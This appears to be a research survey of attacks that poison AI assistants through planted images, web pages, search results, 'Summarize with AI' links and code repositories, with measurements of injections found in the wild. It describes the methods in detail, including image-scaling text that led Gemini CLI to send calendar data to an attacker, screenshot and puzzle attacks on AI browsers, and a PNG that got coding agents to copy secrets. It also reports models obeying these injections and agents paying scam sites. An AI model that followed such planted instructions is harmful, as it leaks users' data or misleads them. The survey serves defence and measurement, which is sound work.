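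In *Vis-Poison* (2026), the attacker chooses a question, takes a genuine picture that supports the right answer, and has an image-editing model change it to support a wrong one. Another model checks whether the edit worked. For example, an edited photo of a shop might show different opening hours on the door. The attack requires no invisible perturbation, and a person who saw the picture might draw the same wrong conclusion as the assistant. Like a false sentence, the picture contains no instruction.

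An edited picture usually affects the results for only one question, but some researchers want one picture to affect many. *FAIRP* (2026), which studies image-only attacks, cites work by Shereen and colleagues on poisoning a collection of visual documents with one image. In principle, an attacker can alter the pixels so that the encoder places the picture near many questions.

Planted content can be retrieved for many questions without making the answers wrong. Zou and colleagues tested a similar idea with text, using strings of random characters that the search would return for many questions. These strings made up at least 97% of the passages the model read, but produced the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time. One picture would probably have similar trouble producing a different false answer to fit each question. It would be better suited to producing the same response every time,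 such as an advertisement or a refusal to answer.

The attacker would also need access to the search system's encoder or a very similar one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on safety filters, pictures built for one encoder rarely worked on another. Visible edits depend less on the encoder because they change what the picture shows.

### What the attacker controls and knows

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) criticise two assumptions in earlier work. Studies of poisoned collections assume that the attacker can add texts to them, and studies of manipulated web pages mostly assume that the search will return those pages.

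The attacker does not need the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their texts, PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 79–93% of them. But the attacker did need to know the topic. The planted texts reached the model for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for pages that anyone can edit and that agents retrieve repeatedly, to find out whether an attacker could reach a whole topic. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open deep-research systems. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved URLs came from sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. An attacker could plant a comment on such a page without having to guess what users will ask.

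The researchers tested this without posting anything online. They intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one page's snippet. As few as 13 words were enough. The altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Multiplying these rates gives an overall rate between 22% and 39%.

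Genuine results limited the damage in at least some cases. When the agent recommended a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin, it also listed real ones. In a test with 460 questions about supplements, altering one page led the agent to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues could not run the full attack on commercial deep-research products because that would have required planting text on the live web.

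In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 live web pages making harmless claims on topics with little or no existing information. Each page made a different claim, for instance that small aircraft are always red. The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims.

The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The rate depended mainly on where the page was:

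- On a site more than six years old, it was 56%.
- On a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google, it was 29%.
- On a new site that they had not submitted, it was zero.

Writing techniques meant to attract AI search, such as opening with a summary and including statistics, had no detectable effect. An attacker who can't get a page into the search results therefore gains little from polishing its text.

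In this study, "appeared" means that the answer repeated the page's content or at least listed its address. Of the answers that repeated the content, 26.8% expressed doubt. The share was 41% when the user asked sceptically and 16% when the user asked neutrally. The assistants repeated claims about breaking news most often and conspiracy theories least often.

The 31% does not apply to a question like the bank's number, for which genuine pages exist. It also applies only if somebody has already led the user to ask about the planted claim or an unusual term. But the researchers used only one page per claim, and several pages that support each other might be more effective.

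The table compares the conditions in the main experiments.

| Study | Where the planted text was | What the attacker knew | Competing genuine material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | A fixed collection, with five texts per question | The exact question | Almost none among the passages read |
| Nestaas and colleagues | The researchers' own site, which most prompts named | The kind of product | None, or real products in some tests |
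| Zhu and colleagues | The material the agent could search | The research task | Ordinary search results |
| Wang and colleagues | The content attached to one product | The product, but not the user | Two simulated rival products |
| Zhang and colleagues | A simulated addition to a real page | Only the topic | Ordinary search results |
| Guerra and colleagues | Live web pages | The claim or term the user would ask about | Little or none, by design |

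None of these experiments tests a commercial assistant with a live page, an ordinary question and strong competition from genuine pages all at once. Such a test could mislead real users, which is a good ethical reason not to run it.

### Where search optimisation ends

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. Search engines encourage some of these changes, such as clear web addresses and image descriptions, and prohibit others, such as stuffing a page with keywords. Nestaas and colleagues found that assistants favour text that closely matches the user's request. A shop that describes its phones as "the best and cheapest" because customers search for those words is following normal advice, even if the claim is untrue. The researchers conclude that the limit of acceptable optimisation is unclear, partly because a rule might require someone to judge whether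 advertising is true.

Wang and colleagues consider instructions to a customer's agent an attack, even if every stated fact is correct, because they think a seller's right to describe a product does not include a right to direct the agent. Guerra and colleagues consider a page an attack if it makes a false claim and is intended to spread it. Their pages used summaries, statistics and citations, which an honest publisher might use too. Zhu and colleagues do not assume an attacker, because a false document could also be an honest mistake.

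A developer can enforce a ban on instructions relatively easily, but it would allow the false helpline number. A ban on false claims would prohibit the number, but it would still allow the seller to tell an agent to promote a product using only true facts.

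## Demonstrations against released products

In October 2023, soon after chat assistants began to accept pictures, Riley Goodside gave one of them an image that looked completely white. It contained an instruction in white text to advertise a sale at a cosmetics chain, and the assistant did so. Vivian (2026) retells the case in *AI 黑魔法（10）* as an early example of instructions hidden in a picture.

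Since then, researchers and journalists have tried similar attacks on many products in use at the time. These tests include parts that laboratory experiments often leave out, such as the maker's filters, the software that prepares images and the assistant's permissions. A success proves that the attack got past all of them at least once, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed once if the researcher tries often enough, and a video of that success looks the same as one of an attack that always works. Makers also update their products without notice, so a demonstration may be out of date before anyone reads about it.

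### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

The most detailed account of such an attack is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published in August 2025. Many products shrink large images before the model sees them. The researchers made images containing text that is invisible at full size but appears after shrinking.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is the nearest-neighbour method, which copies some pixels and discards the rest. Suppose the software reduces a picture of 8 × 8 pixels to a quarter of its width and height. It divides the picture into blocks of 4 × 4 and keeps one pixel from each, marked K here:

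```
K · · · K · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
K · · · K · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · ·
```

The model receives a picture of 2 × 2 pixels, each copied from a pixel marked K. The other 60 pixels have no effect on that picture. The software keeps one pixel in sixteen, or about 6% of the original, and it keeps the same share when it reduces a photo from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,000 × 750.

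If the whole picture is white and the attacker makes one K black, the average brightness of that block falls by only 6% at full size, and a viewer may not notice one dark dot among fifteen white ones. In the small picture, that block becomes a single black pixel. With enough of these pixels, the attacker can form letters.

The perturbations in the earlier experiments changed many pixels slightly, and computing them required a model's weights. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot and needs to know only how the product shrinks images. The shrunken image then contains ordinary legible text, so this is a text-in-image injection that the user can't see. Chen and colleagues found that written instructions stopped working on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when the text was too faint. Image scaling could remove that obstacle, because the text doesn't have to be faint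 to the model to be hidden from the user. But the 2025 demonstration predates both models, so it doesn't show whether they would follow the hidden instructions.

Most products use smoother methods than nearest neighbour. The bicubic method, for example, calculates each new pixel from sixteen old ones but gives some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on those. If the software gave all sixteen the same weight, one black pixel would darken the result by only 6% and the text would stay faint. Trail of Bits nevertheless advises developers not to rely on finding the safest method, because the attack is not limited to the methods the company tested. It recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them.

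The same method of shrinking images can work slightly differently in different software. One program may keep the corner pixel of each block, while another keeps a pixel near the centre. A picture made for the first program would shrink to plain white in the second. The researchers therefore had to identify the method behind each product, using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different methods distort in different ways. A content provider who doesn't know which assistant will read a picture would have to guess the method.

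TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted image-recognition systems that accepted only one image size.

#### How the calendar data got out

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that runs in a terminal. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the program shrank it and sent it to the model without showing the user the result. Shrinking the picture revealed an instruction to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, and the assistant did so through Zapier without asking the user.

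Several conditions had to hold at once:

- The product shrank the picture in a way the attacker had anticipated.
- The user did not see the smaller version.
- The model obeyed the text in it.
- The assistant could read private data and send it elsewhere.
- Its tool calls ran without confirmation.

The last condition held because the default configuration for Zapier marked the connection as trusted, so Gemini CLI approved every call to it automatically. With a stricter setting, the user would have had a chance to stop the transfer. An attacker who only wanted to put a false helpline number in the answer would not have needed the last two conditions.

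Trail of Bits also made the attack work on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer platform Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image, so even an attentive user would not have seen the version the model received. The firm describes the data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI and gives no success rates for any product. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* lists the same products but relies solely on the firm's tests.

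The researchers later presented the work at Black Hat Europe, a security conference. The summary of their talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the argument to other automatic steps, such as audio conversion. Any step that changes content between the user's screen and the model could in principle hide something from the user.

### A false article about hot dogs

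In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether an article on his own website could change what assistants tell other people. He spent 20 minutes writing a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and included invented reporters as well as real ones who had agreed to take part. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account.

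Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google Search's AI Overviews repeated the ranking when Germain asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The other assistants sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After he added a statement that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

Despite the title of Schneier's post, the article almost certainly reached the assistants through search, not training, because developers don't retrain these models within a day. Landymore explains in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that the trick exploits questions that a model's training data can't answer. The experiment therefore tested the search and the model together, whereas many studies of planted pages test only the model.

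The topic made the attack easy because Germain had almost no genuine pages to compete with. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line. Guerra and colleagues faced similarly little competition in their live-web study.

Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Germain, describes two further attempts. Germain had also published an article about invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched Google for the subject during the recording, the AI Overview named officers in Portland and Miami from Germain's article. This is a small but useful replication because someone other than the hoax's author got the false answer from an ordinary search.

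The other attempt, by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, failed. She wrote an article that ranked herself first after a later contest in Paris, but the assistant she tried still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, which gave it more weight in search. The BBC article had said the claim was false, so reports exposing the hoax may have helped keep it in the answers.

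The publicity also makes the original test hard to repeat, because asking about the ranking now tests how an assistant handles a well-known hoax. A reader of Schneier's blog reported that xAI's assistant, Grok, correctly described the article as deliberately fake and mentioned the press coverage.

The OECD's AI incident database entry, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, classes the case as harm that has already happened, although it names no user who believed the ranking. In a more commercial example from Landymore, search consultant Harpreet Chatha asked Google for the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey, and the AI answer drew on press releases from paid distribution services. The example shows how easily advertising can enter an answer about a medical procedure, but it doesn't show that the clinics were bad.

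In 2025, the security company SPLX described websites that recognise AI crawlers and give them false content that human visitors never see. CyberMaterial's *Cloaked AI attack makes crawlers cite lies* reports SPLX's warning that this could spread misinformation. A user who followed the assistant's link to such a site would not find the false claim there, whereas users who opened Germain's article could judge it for themselves.

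### One page and twelve assistants

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the marketing publication Search Engine World tested twelve consumer assistants with the same page about earbuds that do not exist (*Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*). The page contained an off-screen instruction to call the earbuds the best available and add a code to the answer. It also contained a visible, anonymous claim that the battery fails after about three months.

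Each assistant received its own copy of the page with a different code. The tester pasted the address into the chat and asked what a buyer should know, without mentioning security. Server logs showed which assistants had fetched the page.

| Outcome | Assistants |
|---|---|
| Obeyed the hidden line | Mistral |
| Ignored it and warned the user about it | Claude, Grok, Kimi |
| Ignored it without a warning | DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen, ERNIE |
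| Fetched the page but told the user it could not | Perplexity |
| Never fetched the page | ChatGPT, Copilot, Meta AI |

Mistral first summarised the negative review accurately, then added the praise and the code. A user might well have noticed the contradiction. The code appeared only in the hidden line, which proves that the praise came from there too.

Three of the twelve assistants never saw the line, so one in nine is a better figure than the headline one in twelve. ChatGPT told the user that it could not retrieve the page, so its result is no evidence that it resists such instructions. Meta AI wrote a buying guide for the earbuds anyway and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name, but the attack caused neither error.

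The visible claim was more successful than the hidden line. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the battery problem as fact. The other four repeated it but told the user the evidence was weak. Perplexity included the claim in its suggested follow-up questions, even though it said it couldn't read the page. These results fit the concern that training a model to recognise instructions gives little protection against a plain false statement.

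The tester ran every assistant except Perplexity only once. An assistant that obeys such a line in one conversation out of five would pass a single test 80% of the time, so the eight that did not obey may still do so occasionally. The tester chose a very obvious instruction, which is easy for a model to follow but also easy to recognise. Search Engine World expects that subtler wording would work at least as well, but it did not test this. Pasting the address skipped the search step, so the results do not show how many buyers would reach such a page.

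### Browsers that act for the user

An AI browser can click links, fill in forms and use accounts its user is signed in to. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib work for Brave, whose browser has its own assistant and so competes with the products they tested. Their first report, *Agentic Browser Security*, examined Perplexity's browser Comet in 2025. According to Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, a planted Reddit comment made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail and reveal it in the comment box.

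In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a picture could have a similar effect. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. The researchers put faint blue text that a person would hardly see on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the question, and the model treated it as commands for the browser's tools.

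The researchers suspect that Comet used a separate text-recognition program, but they could not check because Comet's code is not public. If it did, the program may have turned faint letters into plain text for the model. Tests that give a faint picture directly to a model could then underestimate the risk in a finished product.

Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, a smaller AI browser. It resisted hidden instructions somewhat but treated visible ones as trusted input. The attack only required the user to ask Fellou to open the attacker's website, because the browser sent the page's text to the model even without a request for a summary.

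The security company LayerX demonstrated an attack on the AI browser Comet, called CometJacking, in which the instructions are in the link itself. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* describes how clicking the link could make Comet consult the user's email and calendar instead of searching the web.

Its later attack, BioShocking, used a puzzle on a web page. In June 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that it had worked on all six products tested:

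- OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas
- Perplexity's Comet
- Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome
- Fellou
- Genspark
- Sigma

The puzzle rewarded deliberately wrong answers, which led the agent to treat the situation as a game with its own rules. The next step sent the agent to the user's work account on GitHub, a website for storing code, where it copied a harmless text file, used in place of real login details, and passed it to the attacker. None of the six agents flagged this as a violation. A real attack would work only if the user were signed in to the account.

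The attack worked on all six products, which suggests a common weakness more strongly than one success would. But neither Mascellino nor The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* gives the number of attempts per product. The company told the makers about the flaw between October 2025 and January 2026, so the original tests were at least five months old when the public heard of them. The tests predate Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in Anthropic's own browser tests, so the two results do not conflict.

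### A PNG file for coding assistants

Coding assistants read whole folders of files, including images that their users may never open. According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published an attack that exploits this on 11 July 2026. The attacker proposes a change to a shared software project that includes a PNG image and a text file. The image contains written instructions, and the text file directs coding assistants to consult the image.

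If the project accepts the change, the attack takes effect only when a developer asks an assistant for something unrelated. The assistant then reads the image, collects passwords and keys from a private file, and writes them into the new code as numbers. Anyone who can read that code can recover the passwords and keys.

Putting the instruction in an image got it past the reviewers. Two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately caught a version with the same kind of instruction in plain text, according to the trade site Cyber Security News. A human reviewer may also read the code and skip the image.

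Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a test of the same model, Claude Sonnet, in three coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, the model followed the hidden instructions and copied the secrets. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the instructions but refused to follow them, and every other model the researchers tried there also refused. The tool controls which files are loaded, what the model may do and which instructions accompany the request, so a test of the model alone would have missed this difference.

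Claude Code does not always resist planted instructions, however. About two weeks earlier, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme had reported hijacking it with hidden prompts in a software project that looked clean. The attack could give an outsider remote access to the developer's computer, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026).

Also in July 2026, DeepKeep demonstrated InkJect, an attack that uses an image that looks blank to a person. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that it could make a model create an extra administrator account. The attack resembles Goodside's white image of 2023, but creating an administrator account is far more serious than producing an advertisement.

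### Which flaws did the makers fix?

The table gives the makers' responses and any later evidence about whether each attack still works.

| Demonstration | Maker's response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment in Comet, 2025 | Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw | Brave's retest still succeeded weeks later |
| Image scaling, August 2025 | None in the reports by Trail of Bits and SecurityWeek | None in those reports |
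| Screenshots in Comet and page text in Fellou, October 2025 | None in Brave's timeline | None in Brave's timeline |
| False article, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI said they knew of the problem and were working on it | The hula-hooping article still worked on Google when the interviewer checked |
| BioShocking, June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic issued fixes, Perplexity closed the report, and the other three did not reply | LayerX considers Atlas fixed but says that Anthropic's fix failed |
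| PNG file, July 2026 | None in Malwarebytes' report | None in that report |

The first row shows why a maker's announcement of a fix is weak evidence by itself. Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports the disagreement and Perplexity's statement that it knew of no stolen data. The fix for ChatGPT Atlas is more credible because the company that found the flaw also lists it as fixed. According to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*, the flaw was reported to OpenAI on 30 October 2025.

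Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws in Gemini products, one of which exposed users' saved information and location, and says that Google fixed all three. But Google declined to fix Gemini's vulnerability to an attack that uses characters a computer can read but a screen does not display, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025).

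A fix may also block only one way to cause the same harm. SC Media reports that after the security company Tracebit attacked Gemini CLI in 2025, Google changed the program to require permission for every shell command. The calendar theft used a connected service, not a shell command, so this change doesn't show that Google blocked that method.

A product may still be vulnerable to a type of attack that fails when retested. For example, if the product starts using different software to shrink images, an image-scaling attack picture made for the old software will stop working, but one made for the new software might still succeed.

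## Counts of real attempts on the web, in links and in email

Researchers and journalists staged nearly all of the attacks described so far. To find out whether anyone else tries them, several teams have searched web pages, links, emails and software projects for instructions aimed at AI systems. These searches count attempts but rarely show whether an assistant read the instructions, and an instruction does not mislead anyone unless an assistant obeys it.

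### Ten instructions per million web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and got 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches and checked them partly by group and partly one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about 10 injections per million addresses, with at least one injection at one address in 124,000.

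The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan computers connected to the internet, and found 3,312 more injections, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help show what such instructions look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched their phrases. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, quote a rate of 13 per million for the open web. That rate is slightly too high because it divides the combined total by the number of Common Crawl addresses alone.

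Most of the injections are copies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which made up 95% of cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another appeared about once on each of 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the combined data, which suggests that those hosts share an operator or a piece of software. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host. The number of people who decided to publish an injection is therefore much smaller than 15,387.

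In Common Crawl, the websites' own operators had added 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others supply to a site, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections on 127 pages, were in comments and other contributions from users. An attacker who wants to exploit the reputation of a well-known site would probably use a comment, as in the Reddit attack on Perplexity's browser.

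About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code and HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. Publishers had usually hidden the rest too, for example with tiny or pale text, and the researchers confirmed only 236 that a visitor could see. Concealment alone is not a sign of bad intent, because a site owner who wants to address a machine has no reason to show the message to human visitors.

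Many of the injections were old. Of the Internet Archive's copies of these pages from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, as did 93% of the copies from three months earlier.

### Attacks on readers and defences against scraping

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by apparent purpose. An injection can have more than one, so the counts add up to more than 15,387. Many site owners object to companies scraping their text, and some respond with instructions meant to spoil the collected data.

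| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

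The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but they also find that much of it targets crawlers and scrapers. In one published example, the writer asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The writer evidently wanted to deter AI companies, not mislead readers. The instruction can still affect an honest user whose assistant fetches the page, because the assistant receives the same text as a scraper. The user might get a string of random numbers instead of a summary, which is annoying, but few people would mistake it for an answer.

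Reputation manipulation is closest to the attacks on honest users described earlier and makes up about 10% of the total. It includes 1,040 injections written to promote a product or other content and 502 written to get a positive review. In 542 cases, the aim is to make the AI system cite the page as an authority, but 541 of these come from a single host. Even if all 1,521 cases had been on Common Crawl, the rate would be only 1.3 per million addresses.

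One template instructs the assistant to tell the user to visit a different website, which is exactly the redirection harm. It appears 1,262 times on 359 pages, but all of those pages are on one host, so the evidence for redirection in this data comes largely from one publisher. The researchers did not publish the addresses, to avoid singling out site owners, so readers can't tell whether the destination is a scam or the publisher's preferred site.

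Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, regardless of who wrote the text. In 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI systems. Only 43 were attacks by this definition, or one per 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the 2,281 were messages from software projects to their own agents.

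Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal passwords, keys or other secrets, and 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated job. The remaining eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by making it apply a label the attacker chose. Forging a verdict most resembles misleading a user, because a project's maintainers rely on the agent's labels. More than half of the attacks addressed a specific agent run by the project, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields. These attackers had studied their target, whereas most web injections are copies of a generic text.

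Hidden instructions can be far more common where the writer expects an AI reader and has something to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite another team's finding of hidden instructions in about 1% of real résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate on Common Crawl. The honest user here is the employer, who wants a fair ranking of the applicants. An average over the whole web is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a particular task.

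### How often models obeyed the real instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They chose 100 different injections, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for 5,200 trials.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
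| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

On plain text, the three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, obeyed 8% of the time. The other groups averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Across all four forms, the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in five of 800 trials.

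The researchers attribute the difference between plain text and the other forms to clues in the page's structure. The code can show that a sentence is hidden, whereas plain text puts it next to ordinary sentences. However, some trials failed because the HTML code or full server response was too long for the model. Leaving out those trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, so the failures can't directly explain most of the difference. They may still distort the comparison, because the small models that followed the instructions most often also failed most often on long pages. The snapshot is a better comparison with plain text, since it rarely caused a failure.

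In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German. A warning in an answer therefore does not prove that the rest of the answer is sound.

These rates can't be applied directly to misleading recommendations. Many of the real injections contain absurd instructions, such as an order to print random numbers, which openly conflicts with a request for a summary. Praise for a product fits into a summary much more easily, and the hidden instructions that Nestaas and colleagues planted worked well when the user had asked for a recommendation. But commercial assistants may have filters that a bare model lacks.

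Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five newer models, which acted as the kind of agent each attack targeted. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, fully or partly carried out eight of the attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none. Each model faced each attack only once, so a model with no failures in 43 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but also left the maintainer without the requested work.

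The small model's result matters because developers often choose small, fast models for agents that read every incoming message. In both studies, most current large models did well against the instructions that people actually publish, which are much cruder than the text that Chen and colleagues refined over hundreds of tests.

### Google's repeated scans

In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. The researchers searched for common injection phrases and had Gemini classify each match by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding text. People then checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many of these were educational material about prompt injection.

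The injections that remained had a wide range of aims:

- Pranks, such as changing the assistant's tone
- Guidance for AI summaries, such as extra context that readers should have
- Promotion of the publisher's business over others
- Deterrence of AI agents, in one case with a link to a page that never stops loading
- Theft of data
- Destruction, such as deleting the files on a user's computer

Google found little sophistication in these attempts. It found few attempts at theft, and its published example of one was a site owner's experiment. It did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Some of the promotional text was more elaborate and seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

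Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google ran the same search on several editions of the archive, which makes this better evidence of a trend than a single count. But it did not publish the counts, and a 32% rise could easily be due to chance if it was from 50 cases to 66, though a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 would be harder to explain that way. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, one site accounted for 1,262 injections, so even a large rise could come from very few publishers.

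It is also unclear how much of the increase involves attempts to mislead users. Google's headings label only theft and destruction as "malicious". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which summarizes the report, also counts search manipulation as malicious. If Google's headings reflect the category it measured, the 32% increase does not cover pages that try to promote a product through an assistant.

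Help Net Security also covers findings that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, and another designed to redirect AI agents' payments to a donation link. It saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

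Forcepoint considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise. That is reasonable for theft and unauthorised payments, which require tools, but it underestimates the danger of a false helpline number or a link to a fake bank, where the user carries out the harmful step.

### Hidden requests behind a "Summarize with AI" button

Researchers at Microsoft found a method that relies on the user's own click. Many websites offer a button labelled "Summarize with AI", and some companies use it to send the assistant an additional request:

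1. The button is a link to a well-known assistant, and the link contains a complete prompt.
2. A user who wants a summary clicks it.
3. The assistant opens in the user's own account with that prompt already entered.
4. The prompt asks for a summary of the page. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
5. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

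In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it strongly recommends the company behind the post.

Developers train models to distrust outside content, such as instructions on a web page, but the prompt behind the button arrives as a message from the user. Users are allowed to tell an assistant what to remember, so even an assistant that perfectly separated instructions from outside data would still have reason to obey the prompt. It is still a third-party content attack, because the company wrote the request and the user wanted only a summary.

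The effect can also outlast the conversation, because a saved memory carries over into new ones until the user deletes it. In Schlarmann and Hein's 2026 experiments, the effect of the altered photos ended with the conversation.

An attentive user may notice the prompt before clicking, because the link contains the full text and browsers usually show a link when the pointer rests on the button. In Microsoft's demonstration, the prompt also appears in the assistant's input field. But Microsoft says the prompt runs automatically after the click, so a user may see it there only after the assistant has acted on it.

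Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and legal services. Every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Besides a request for trust, some prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store in its memory.

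The researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed to website owners as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. A company can install one as a plugin without knowing how prompt injection works, and perhaps without considering it an attack. The use of these tools may explain why the prompts are so similar.

Microsoft did not measure how often the prompts worked. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce Copilot behaviour that others had reported. It also does not report how many links it reviewed or the number of clicks. The finding is solid evidence that ordinary companies try to bias assistants, but it does not show how many assistants they have biased. The review would also have missed any button whose link never appeared in an email.

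### Vendor reports on payment scams and phishing

Security companies have described attempts by people who are clearly criminals. These companies sell protection against such attacks and choose which cases to publish. Their reports can show that an attempt happened, but not how common such attempts are.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or in the cryptocurrency ether. The publishers filled the page with search terms so that agents would find it. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each of which led to a similar website.

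Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a closed environment without real money. The agent made the payment with four of 26 models: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring the agent to ask its user before paying would have given the user a chance to stop the payment.

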